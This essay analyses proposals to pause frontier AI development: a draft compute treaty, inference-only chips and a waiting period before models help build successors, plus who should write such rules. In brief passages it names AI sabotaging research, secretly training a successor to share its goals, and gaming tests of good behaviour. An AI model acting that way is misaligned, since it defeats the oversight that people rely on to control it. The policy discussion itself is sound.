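The ban starts at a hundredth of the compute threshold in American law. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and they think setting it too high would do much more harm than setting it too low. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

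The treaty's wording closes several loopholes. It defines a "training run" as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and RL, so developers can't avoid the limits by renaming a stage. The separate limit on older models restricts how much more RL a developer can give an existing base model. The hypothetical model with 10^12 active parameters used 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP for RL, which is 350 times what the treaty would allow. Developers also can't lower their FLOP count by switching to less precise numbers. The treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors don't have to prove intent.

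For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors would check that the code used only techniques from an approved list. Compute thresholds become less meaningful as methods improve, and the list partly addresses this problem because inspectors could refuse to approve more efficient methods, though this would only restrict runs they knew about.

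The treaty's technical body could also lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. This would be much faster than passing a new law, but either government could block a lasting change.

To enforce the limits, governments would need to know where AI chips are and what they are doing. Within 120 days, each country would have to house every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) in a facility that it had declared to the technical body. Large data centers could stay where they were, under private ownership, but a company with a small cluster might have to send its chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Countries would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

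Inspectors would monitor the declared sites with cameras and power measurements, and could rerun some of the reported work to check the reports. They could also restrict the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than inference does, so chips with slow connections can serve customers but are of little use for large training runs. If inspectors could not determine what the chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off. Scher and colleagues estimate that tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips would take two to five years to develop, and until then inspectors would need physical access.

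The treaty would also forbid or control research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, research on training across many small sites, and the design of better AI chips. It would permit research on particular applications, such as diagnosing diseases. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development.

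### What the treaty would miss and what it would cost

The 16-chip rule fits the main training limit well. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, at half their maximum speed with 8-bit numbers, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. But the rule fits the limit on further training of existing models less well, because at the same speed those chips would reach that limit, 10^23 FLOP, in about 73 days. A small group could therefore download an existing model and exceed the limit without owning enough chips to be inspected.

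Such a group could also run a strong model unsupervised. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the top open-weight models, which Barnett puts at around 1,000 gigabytes. Scher and colleagues accepted unsupervised inference because running the AI systems of August 2025 did not seem to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. METR has since found that Anthropic's use of AI probably explains much of the recent speed-up in the progress of Anthropic's models, which makes that assumption harder to defend. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones.

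If existing models can do dangerous research, limiting training is not enough. Scher describes using programs to check every prompt and output for forbidden research. But inference needs few chips, so these checks would provide high confidence that no such research was happening only if virtually all relevant clusters ran them. Governments would then have to find clusters even smaller than 16 H100s, and the treaty's drafters already expect that finding clusters of fewer than 100 H100s may be quite difficult. The treaty would therefore have worked better in 2025 than it would now, as its drafters warned.

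The technical body could authorize training runs that exceed the limits if they were for medicine, self-driving cars or other uses it considered safe. The drug company's harmless protein model might qualify, but either the United States or China could veto the decision. The company might also have to show international officials its training code and data.

The treaty would burden AI researchers more, because it forbids publishing, funding or teaching prohibited research. Scher and colleagues compare this to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen produced it. It is still unclear whether this is constitutional. A 1979 case about plans to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb might have settled the question, but the government dropped it.

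The drafters acknowledge that the treaty would also give up the American lead in AI and that an authoritarian government could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. They argue that the current race is a greater threat to freedom, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

The treaty has no fixed end date. Conditions for ending it might include several years of success in alignment research and broad agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence. But researchers would have to do most of this research on existing or weaker models, because the treaty forbids training stronger ones without special permission. Nora Belrose objects that a pause deprives safety researchers of the models they need to study, and her objection applies strongly to this treaty.

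The treaty would also have to cover nearly every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They modeled parts of the text on the 1970 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* cites that same treaty as evidence against an AI treaty. The 1970 treaty recognized five nuclear powers, and four more countries have since acquired the bomb.

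Scher and colleagues think the nuclear treaty probably kept the number of nuclear-armed states lower than it would otherwise have been. But they also think a single superintelligence anywhere could be as dangerous as a nuclear war, so an AI treaty with the same record would be a failure by their standard. Their draft is therefore stricter. Members would have to help prevent non-members from building superintelligence, or at least not obstruct the effort, and could disrupt a project if sanctions failed.

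### Chips that can run models but not train them

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause". Three of them, the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, summarized it in Mint. Under the proposal, factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, and governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones became available. People could keep using existing AI models, but eventually nobody would have enough suitable hardware to train better ones.

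The plan relies on a difference between running a model and training it. A chip runs a model by combining the input with the model's stored numbers to produce the next token. Training also requires a backward pass, in which the chips work out how each number should change and store the new values. They have to keep intermediate results from the first pass until the backward pass uses them. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that every chip in a training run must also share its results with all the others before the next step can begin. When a model is writing an answer, the main constraint is how quickly the chips can read its numbers from memory.

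The most restrictive type of inference-only chip has an approved model's numbers built into its circuits. Such a chip can't train the model because nobody can change the numbers. Chips for specific models already exist, but they sell poorly because new models soon make them obsolete. A pause would make them a better investment. But if someone found a dangerous fault in the model, its developer could not correct it by retraining. Operators could filter the chip's inputs and outputs, but a full repair would require new chips.

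In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Holliday described more flexible chips, which restrict the operations needed for training and could be set to run only approved models. Someone might find a way around such restrictions. Some training methods also need no backward pass. Instead, a program makes small random changes to a model's numbers and keeps those that help. These methods are generally far less efficient for large models, and the authors claim only that training on inference-only chips would be impractical, not impossible.

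Officials would mainly have to control production, which is easier than watching every AI developer. The plan relies on there being few suppliers. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, only the German company Zeiss makes their mirrors, and refined rare earths and high-purity quartz come from a few sources. The lithography machines are also hard to smuggle, because shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Koopmanschap and Barten think building a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today.

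China is the country most likely to build a complete supply chain of its own. Fithian said it has come closest but still depends on foreign components. He thought other countries could slow a superpower that openly refused to join, but that forcing it to pause would be much harder than getting it to agree. The plan therefore assumes that the United States and China each want to pause if they can verify that the other has paused.

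### Technical weaknesses of inference-only chips

Inference-only chips can still produce training data. In *Ban the H20* (2025), Somala made a related argument about American export controls, which focused on training hardware. Reasoning models can generate high-quality text, which developers use to train a stronger base model and then a stronger reasoning model. Somala concluded that access to inference chips itself drives AI progress.

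In the earlier distillation example, writing the training text took about 77% of the compute. Inference-only chips could do that part, so a cheater would need hidden training chips only for the rest.

RL is harder to divide in this way. Generating attempts is inference, but the model changes during training and developers usually want attempts from its latest version. A chip with fixed weights would keep producing attempts from the old version. A chip that can load new weights could generate useful attempts unless it accepted only approved models. The most restrictive chips therefore prevent more kinds of evasion but are the least useful for legitimate work.

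AI systems running on inference-only chips could also do research on training methods. Holliday said the chips would prevent a model from improving itself by training a successor, whether people or the model managed the process. The chips would prevent such training from running on them, but a model running on them could still invent a better training method and write the code for someone to use on other hardware. A rule that the chips run only approved models would help only if those models were poor at AI research or had effective safeguards against doing it.

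### Whether a hardwired pause could last a decade

Eichengreen and two co-authors claim that the pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Suppose a cheater hides 1,000 H100s. In ten months these can perform about 10^25 operations, a fortieth of the minimum estimate for training GPT-6 Astra. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, the cheater will be able to match Astra after about two years. If it becomes 2.8 times as efficient each year, the slower estimate, matching Astra will take about three and a half years. It would take a decade only if efficiency improved by no more than about 45% a year.

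Scher and colleagues could reply that matching Astra would not advance the frontier. They estimate that training a significantly better model would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. They also say AI chips typically last only a few years, and a cheater would struggle to replace hidden ones once production had stopped. With fewer chips for testing new methods, researchers would probably improve efficiency more slowly.

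Anthropic disclosed that some frontier models took less than 10^26 FLOP, at most a quarter of the compute in this example, which weakens the authors' case. Small experiments could also continue, and Peter Barnett found that they are enough to develop many training techniques. Mint proposes controls on chips, lithography machines and rare earths, not research. A decade therefore seems plausible only if governments find nearly all the old chips and efficiency gains slow sharply.

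The start of the pause would also be difficult because designing and producing enough inference-only chips would take time, and existing chips would have to keep serving customers until then. Governments would need to register the existing chips and check that nobody was using them for training, much as under the draft treaty. Fithian expects most chips to be traceable because companies report expensive equipment to get tax deductions. Tax records should work for ordinary American businesses, but they would be less reliable for tracing smuggled chips or those in a secret government project.

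Governments might be able to shorten this period by modifying existing chips. The AI Futures Project recommends developing an "inference-only retrofitting solution" before any international agreement. It warns that countries might otherwise have to shut down most of their AI chips temporarily.

The plan would also slow the restart of training after the pause. Developers couldn't train on inference-only chips, so they would have to wait for factories to produce new training chips. This is an advantage because it would limit the sudden catch-up that a stockpile of chips makes possible, though better methods could still accumulate during the pause. The slow restart would be a disadvantage if governments decided that the pause had been a mistake.

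Agreement between the United States and China would also have to last. The paper describes it as a repeated game, in which a government that cheats gains something now but loses the benefits of future cooperation once others find out. It acknowledges that leaders may not be patient enough for that loss to deter them. The argument is weaker if the first country to build superintelligence could gain a permanent advantage, because later retaliation might not matter.

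### Who would pay for a hardwired pause

A ban on making training chips would take away chip makers' most advanced products. On September 14, 2026, after AI executives called for a slowdown, Nvidia's shares fell 3%, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6% (Los Angeles Times, *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026). An actual ban would probably have a larger effect. Nvidia could sell inference-only chips, but Stratechery notes that part of its current lead comes from the fast networking that training requires.

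Data center owners could also lose a lot of money. McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute* puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $700 billion in 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure. They would lose only part of this, because their buildings and power supplies would remain useful and old chips could run models until replacements arrived. If governments retired chips only when they would have worn out anyway, the cost would be fairly small, but chips that can train models would stay in use for longer.

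The leading AI developers would lose future models but could gain market power. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, told Allyn that under an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. He estimated that his own institute was about six months behind. A hardwired pause could make such a gap last especially long, because manufacturers might design chips around only a few approved models. Eichengreen and two co-authors acknowledge that frontier developers could become "privileged monopolists" and would need regulation.

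Universities and drug companies would lose training chips as well. The authors suggest "scientific preserves", which are internationally governed sites where researchers could use training chips for work they had declared and made transparent. The drug company could train its protein model there if it were willing to disclose the work. But someone would have to decide which projects to admit and check that researchers did only the work they had declared. The preserves would also contain much of the world's remaining legal training capacity, so a government that seized one could restart training quickly.

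### Making a new model wait before it helps build the next

A waiting period leaves training legal but delays the use of the finished model in AI research, whereas the other two designs restrict who can train a model. It addresses the fear that each new model could immediately start work on its successor, and that each generation might arrive faster than the one before. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei does not think current models can build their successors on their own, but expects that models could in the near future.

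The waiting period has three versions, and the longest is almost 20 times as long as the shortest. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait that begins when it finishes training a model more capable than its predecessors. During the wait, once the company considers internal use safe, it may use the model for safety tests and alignment work, but not for research to make future models more capable.

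Amodei proposes that the law require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for models with a significant jump in capability. According to Revista EyN's *Anthropic pone un límite al uso de IA*, an authority could extend the wait, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work.

The AI Futures Project suggests that developers use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, though it calls this a best guess. It also considers a fixed limit on the capability of models used for AI research. A time limit is easier to apply because a regulator needs to know only when training ended.

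In each round of feedback, a model helps build a successor that then helps build another. A round has to last at least as long as the wait, so the wait limits the number of rounds in a year. The table also shows how far the lab's AI assistants would lag behind the newest model, on average, if the lab finished a new model every 60 days.

| Wait | Maximum rounds of feedback in a year | Average number of generations behind |
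|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 0.2 |
| 60 days | 6 | 1 |
| 90 days | 4 | 1.5 |
| Nine months | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Anthropic's 14-day wait would have little effect at this pace, because the lab could use its newest model for research about three quarters of the time. If models began to arrive every two weeks, the lab would always be about one generation behind. The rule is attractive partly because it has a larger effect when progress is faster. The AI Futures Project thinks even people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect.

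With a nine-month wait, the public would probably get new models before their developers could use them for AI research, so outsiders would have time to discover problems. The wait would also delay a model's first opportunity to sabotage research or secretly train its successor to share its goals.

A waiting period doesn't stop progress. People can keep working on new models with help from older ones, and a developer can train as large a model as it can afford. Once a model that can do AI research on its own is nine months old, its developer can use it. Each round of using a model to build a better one would still take at least nine months, but by then a single round might produce a large jump in capability. The AI Futures Project therefore considers the rule inferior to a well-run system in which independent assessors limit each company's risk.

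### Loopholes in the clock

The wait starts when training ends, so the rule needs to define that moment. Developers save intermediate versions of a model during training, and some of these may be better at research than the previous model. If the rule covers only finished models, a developer could use an intermediate version right away. Developers also keep adjusting models after the main training run. If every adjustment restarted the clock, a minor repair could make an old model unavailable for research for another nine months. If no adjustment did, a developer could start the clock early and add most of the model's abilities afterward.

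Amodei's condition that a model represent a "significant jump" means that minor repairs don't restart the waiting period, but it brings back the problem of measuring capability. A developer could release ten small improvements, none of them significant on its own, and use each one immediately. A regulator could prevent this by comparing every new version with the last model that had completed the waiting period.

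A law would also have to cover a developer's use of other companies' models. Otherwise two developers could each use the other's newest model while waiting to use their own. The AI Futures Project's wording closes this loophole by covering any AI that assists with AI research. Read literally, that wording would also stop a student from using a recent coding assistant on a machine learning assignment, so the law would need to apply only to frontier developers. With that restriction, a waiting period would cause much less collateral damage than a treaty or a chip ban, because the drug company and the universities could train their models as before.

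Developers in other countries would not have to wait unless their own governments imposed the same rule. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. A waiting period might be hard to verify because inspectors would have to see what a company's employees ask its models to do. A prohibited request might need only a few chips and look much like ordinary programming.

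### Separating capability work from safety work

Anthropic's rule and Amodei's proposal both allow safety work during the wait, so someone has to decide what counts as safety work. Some cases are easy to classify, such as a new model searching for security holes in the company's network (security work) or designing a more efficient training method (capability work).

Other tasks are both safety and capabilities work. Suppose a new model checks thousands of RL tasks and corrects those that reward cheating. This should make the next model more honest, but also more capable, because it will spend more of its training learning to do the tasks properly. Or suppose testers want to know how much the new model could speed up AI research. The most direct test is to have it do AI research, and the company can keep any good ideas it produces.

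The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and points out that a regulator would know less about the research than the company does. One of its answers is to allow no exceptions if they make the rule too complicated or too easy to game. Researchers then could not use their best model to study safety, or perhaps even to monitor other models.

Its other answer is to require publication. A developer would set aside a share of its computing power for safety research, starting at perhaps 5%, and publish the results and most of the code. It could not use the rest for AI safety research. A developer that used the safety share to improve its models would pay the full cost and give the benefits to its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat. Auditors would mainly have to check that the work was public, without judging its purpose.

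Publication would not remove the problem entirely. A developer might avoid studying its most advanced systems if it had to reveal how they worked, which would make the research less useful. If auditors let the developer withhold too much, it could hide capability work again. Publishing a method that improves capabilities would also help other developers, including any the rule does not cover.

### The three designs compared

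| | Draft treaty | Hardwired pause | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials measure | Training FLOP, the location and use of chips, and research | Chip designs and production, and the use of old chips until they are gone | When a model finished training and what its developer uses it for |
| Who is bound | All member countries, led by the United States and China | Chip makers and owners in both countries, and ideally elsewhere | Frontier developers in countries that adopt it |
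| What gets through | Small or hidden training runs, and unsupervised inference on small clusters | Training on hidden chips, with data from approved models | Larger training runs, research with older models, and capability work presented as safety work |
| Who else pays | AI researchers, owners of small clusters and developers of specialized models | Chip makers, smaller AI companies and researchers who need training chips | Few others, if the law covers only frontier developers |
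| How long it could last | Decades, if secret research and training remain limited | A decade or more according to its authors, but perhaps only a few years if hidden chips and efficiency gains go unchecked | Indefinitely, though it slows progress without stopping it |

The draft treaty removes most of the ambiguity about what counts as training, but it makes governments responsible for finding small clusters and policing research. A hardwired pause removes the need to monitor how people use each new chip and prevents a stockpile of training chips, but governments have to find the old chips, and whoever approves models for the new ones gains a lot of power. A waiting period needs no compute limit and leaves most outsiders alone, but it depends on auditors who can see inside AI companies and recognize capability work. It also lets developers train a dangerous model, which the other two designs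 are meant to prevent.

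## Who should write the rules

A waiting period needs auditors who can tell capability work from safety work, and a compute treaty needs inspectors who can read training code. Many of the people who could do these jobs work for the companies whose training a pause would stop. This makes it hard to decide how much of a pause's rules engineers should write.

### What a drafter has to know

Suppose a law forbids any training run above 10^26 FLOP. A developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, saves it, and starts another run of the same size from the saved copy. A lawyer could argue that both runs are legal, even though the final model was trained with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. An engineer would advise the drafter to count all the compute used to train a model, across all runs. Engineers notice this kind of workaround because they routinely save and restart training runs.

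Choosing a measure takes similar knowledge. An outsider would not guess that a limit on pretraining loss could stop GPT-4.5 and allow the more capable o3. Revising a limit requires recent figures on how efficiently companies train their models, and the companies keep most of those figures secret.

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic did not push for binding rules in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. A law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks. Anthropic instead supported transparency laws, hoping the evidence they produced would help legislators write better rules later. This position was convenient for a company that would have had to obey the rules, but it was also reasonable, since a rule written then around pretraining would soon have gone out of date.

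The people who train models have also said they need help. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter of July 28, 2026, in which employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government to work with other countries on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist and Google's head of AI safety.

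The letter suggests that many experts doubted companies could build these tools alone, but it gives much less guidance on what the rules should be. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, so their staff risked little by signing. It proposed no limit, and four months later two of its best-known signatories, Kaplan and Pachocki, were publicly disagreeing about what to measure.

### Experts who work for the companies

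An engineer at a frontier lab may own shares in the company and will usually want its work to continue. That engineer could write a rule that is technically sound but lenient toward the company, and few outsiders would notice.

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had written. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the head of the company's federal affairs team, who explained that policymakers wanted to see its ideas written as legislation, so Anthropic put them into legal language and sent the text to a few congressional offices. Legislatures often get expertise this way, because a company can afford specialists that a congressional office can't.

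Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from two members of Congress. He argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. He concluded that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its concern for safety. The company replied that the draft did not include everything it wanted in law.

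Company experts sometimes recommend rules that would hurt their employers. For example, Anthropic supports a lower compute threshold, which it expects would affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. But that expectation rests on private figures about how efficiently each company trains its models, so outsiders cannot fully verify it.

A legislature can reduce the problem by asking company engineers for facts but having someone else draft the rules. Many of the best analyses of pause rules already come from outside the companies. Peter Barnett's study of research compute and Koopmanschap and Barten's study of hidden data centers both relied on public information, so outsiders can do a lot of the design work. But they can't set or update a limit on current models without company data, so a law would have to compel companies to provide it.

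### Experts who disagree

Experts who disagree can still agree on points that are useful to a drafter. Pachocki and Kaplan both accept that pretraining loss doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, so a drafter could safely conclude that a limit on loss alone would be a mistake. The danger of a bad rule is greater when a legislature consults only one expert or company and never hears about the dispute.

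Experts with access to the same private company information also disagree about how much it proves. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR was more favorable about the August report, agreeing that the risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

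*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives a more basic reason for doubt. Cotra argues that the science of how people could lose control of AI is immature, with no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Models may do well on tests of good behavior because training has taught them to game the tests. Companies also don't make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra worries that people are discussing how to verify and audit safety before anyone has worked out what to check.

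If Cotra is right, experts can help much more with some parts of a rule than with others. Engineers can count FLOP and list the ways a developer might avoid a limit, but their assessments of how dangerous a model is are mostly judgment. Cotra wants the evidence to be public because safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opinions they can't examine.

### How much risk to accept

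Even a perfect measurement would leave some questions that engineers are no better qualified to answer than anyone else.

| Question | Can technical experts answer it? |
|---|---|
| How much compute does it take this year to match GPT-6 Astra? | Yes, with company data |
| How could a developer raise its measured loss without weakening the model? | Yes |
| How often does a weapons test miss a dangerous model? | Partly, since a failed attempt proves little |
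| How many harmless projects may a rule stop to catch one dangerous one? | No |
| How many deaths count as a catastrophe? | No |
| How long may patients wait for new drugs while safety research catches up? | No |

Statisticians can calculate how many harmless projects a rule would stop and how many dangerous ones it would miss, but they have no special authority to decide which balance is acceptable. Suppose 1,000 projects apply for permission, 10 of them are dangerous, and the regulator uses the three imperfect tests from the earlier example. If failing any test is enough to stop a project, the regulator stops about 268 harmless projects and almost never misses a dangerous one. If a project must fail two tests, the regulator stops about 28 harmless projects and misses about one dangerous one. The stricter rule therefore stops about 240 more harmless projects to catch about one more dangerous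 one.

A technical decision can also contain a choice about risk. An engineer who estimates that models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP and sets the limit at 10^25 to be safe has decided how cautious everyone else should be. It would be better for experts to report the estimate and its uncertainty, and for elected officials to choose the safety margin.

Knowing how to train a model doesn't help anyone decide whether a threat of 40 deaths should be enough to block it. It wouldn't be enough under Anthropic's draft bill, which would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). California's SB 53 uses similar figures to help define the risks that a developer must explain to the public. The draft would use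 them to determine which models officials may stop.

### The recombinant DNA pause and Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that they might accidentally create a bacterium that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One was putting genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into bacteria that did not naturally carry them. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The committee asked only for caution about using other animal DNA.

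Researchers appear to have complied. The wording helped because it defined the forbidden experiments by their ingredients. A biologist knew before starting whether an experiment used DNA from an animal virus, and nobody had to assess how dangerous the result would be.

In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California, along with some lawyers and journalists. They replaced most of the pause with graded rules. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms and filtered air. Scientists could also use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, a safeguard that took a biologist's knowledge to devise. A few experiments stayed off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned the recommendations into guidelines for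 the laboratories it supported. It relaxed them over the following years as the work proved safer than many had feared.

Asilomar is probably the best example of experts designing a good pause. They defined it clearly, ended it within eight months and replaced it with rules that became looser as evidence came in. But the organizers also decided which questions to consider. They left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, and concentrated on accidents. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to start and end the moratorium.

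Cambridge, Massachusetts, had residents rather than scientists judge whether the risks were acceptable. In 1976 its city council halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents, none of them specialists in the field. After months of questioning scientists on both sides, the board recommended letting the work go ahead with somewhat stricter safeguards than NIH required, and the council agreed.

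### The gain-of-function funding pause

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In 2011, two research groups reported that they had altered bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. Virologists disagreed about whether the knowledge was worth the risk of an accident, and by 2014 each side had published statements with many signatures.

On October 17, 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for work that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route. The pause exempted tests on naturally occurring strains, unless researchers expected the tests to have the same effect. The government also asked scientists it had already funded for such work to stop voluntarily.

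This wording depended on an experiment's expected result, so officials had to predict results, much as an AI regulator would have to predict a model's capabilities. The Berg letter had depended mostly on ingredients. Listing three viruses made the rule easier to apply, but it did not cover other viruses or privately funded research.

The clearest mistake came from the word "mammals" in the pause's wording. Ordinary mice do not get sick from the MERS virus, so researchers who want to test a drug or vaccine often adapt the virus to mice. The adapted virus is more harmful in a mammal, but not obviously more dangerous to people. The pause stopped this work along with the experiments that had caused the alarm.

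Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, said in 2017 that the pause had initially stopped 21 projects and that the agency had later exempted 10. Five of those were on MERS and five on influenza. The policy allowed exemptions for work urgently needed to protect public health or national security. Nearly half of the projects were therefore exempted before the pause ended, which suggests that the people who wrote it could have made it narrower.

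The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert body, was responsible for recommending a replacement. It used a risk assessment of more than 1,000 pages by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, a separate ethics study, and two public meetings at the National Academies. Gryphon mostly compared the risk of the altered viruses with that of ordinary ones, because the data were too poor to estimate the absolute chance of a pandemic.

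In May 2016, the board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. It proposed to drop the list of viruses and ask whether the work was likely to produce a pathogen that could spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. This rule was better because it covered viruses that the pause had missed and no longer treated harm to mice as a sign of danger to people. But the board did not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. It advised officials to fund a project only if the benefits justified the risk, which left that judgment to them.

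The government adopted a version of this advice in December 2017 and ended the pause after just over three years. By early 2023, it had sent only three projects through the new review. Critics thought the definition let too much research avoid review and objected that the government did not name the reviewers.

US policy changed again in May 2025, when President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the White House had written a stricter policy. He also ordered an end to such funding in China, Iran and some other countries. The order covered any infectious agent or toxin and listed seven kinds of dangerous result. NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, including studies of tuberculosis. The White House had 120 days to write the new policy and missed the deadline in September. Whether or not the new rule was wiser, scientists'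 years of work refining a definition had not settled the political question, and an elected president could replace that definition with a single order.

### Differences between the biology pauses and AI

The 1974 pause began before biotechnology was much of an industry, so most of the scientists who wrote its terms were giving up experiments rather than sales. Anthropic and OpenAI would be giving up products that bring in billions of dollars. Most of the laboratories also depended on government grants, so a funding pause worked without inspectors or new criminal laws. AI companies raise their own money, so a government would have to forbid their work rather than withhold funding.

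Biologists could also test their safeguards by putting a weakened bacterium in soil, or feeding it to an animal, and checking whether the bacterium survived. There is no equally convincing way to test whether an AI system that behaves well under observation would also behave well unobserved. Letting experts write the rules worked at Asilomar partly because the experts soon learned that they had been too cautious. An AI pause could last much longer without producing such clear evidence.

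### Statutes, agencies and panels

Governments can bring technical knowledge into a rule in several ways, which differ mainly in who makes the final decision and how quickly the rule can change.

| Arrangement | Who sets the limit | How quickly it can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed statute | The legislature | Often years | Goes out of date |
| Agency | Officials, within a law | Weeks or months | Needs scarce staff and may grow close to the companies |
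| EU AI Act | The Commission, with advice from a scientific panel | A few months after the Commission acts | The panel depends on the Commission to get company data |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly advice | At least one legislative session | The legislature can ignore the advice |
| Evaluators inside companies | Nobody, since evaluators only report | Reports can come at any time | Companies choose the evaluators and can remove evidence |

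The EU has the most developed system for separating advice from decisions. A scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers, can warn the Commission about a dangerous model even if it is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Commission can then treat it as a model with systemic risk, and can consider the model's abilities and number of users as well as its compute. If the Commission changes the threshold, the European Parliament and the member states' governments normally have three months to object, which they can extend to six.

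California gives its experts less power but clearer instructions. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year and recommend changes. It must favor definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before they start training, and that outsiders can verify. No current measure does well on all three. Compute is simple and available in advance, but outsiders can't verify it while companies keep their figures secret. A score on a public benchmark is easier to verify but is available only after the model exists.

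Amodei's November 2026 proposal would let a government agency set capability thresholds and revise them without waiting for Congress. His June essay suggests that a government agency, or private organizations under government supervision, could test models above a compute threshold. Officials could block a model only because of risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research, and the law would guard against political favoritism.

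The private version needs an extra safeguard against conflicts of interest. If developers choose and pay their testers, a tester that fails too many models may lose customers. Credit rating firms had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks selling mortgage securities paid for the ratings. An agency could avoid this by assigning testers to developers and paying them from a common fund.

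The agency may be hard to staff. Portfolio reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman does not think any regulator yet has the necessary technical skills. He suggests giving more work to the large auditing organizations that already inspect finance and aviation. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis proposes a body funded by the industry, run by technical experts and overseen by the US government. It would resemble FINRA, the organization that polices American stockbrokers. Such a body could pay competitive salaries, but its budget would come from the companies it regulates.

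In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue for a new public agency instead. To show what happens without one, they describe how, in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, a tool meant for foreign trade, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. The process was much faster than legislation, but the public had little chance to learn what the companies had promised or why officials were satisfied.

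A legislature could combine speed with political control by setting the purpose of a limit and the range within which an agency may adjust it. Suppose a law let the agency set a compute limit anywhere from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. If training became six times as efficient each year, the agency could start at the top of the range and keep the limit equally strict for about two and a half years by lowering it, before it needed new authority. The legislature would have to choose the range and say how cautious the agency should be, leaving the calculations to the agency.

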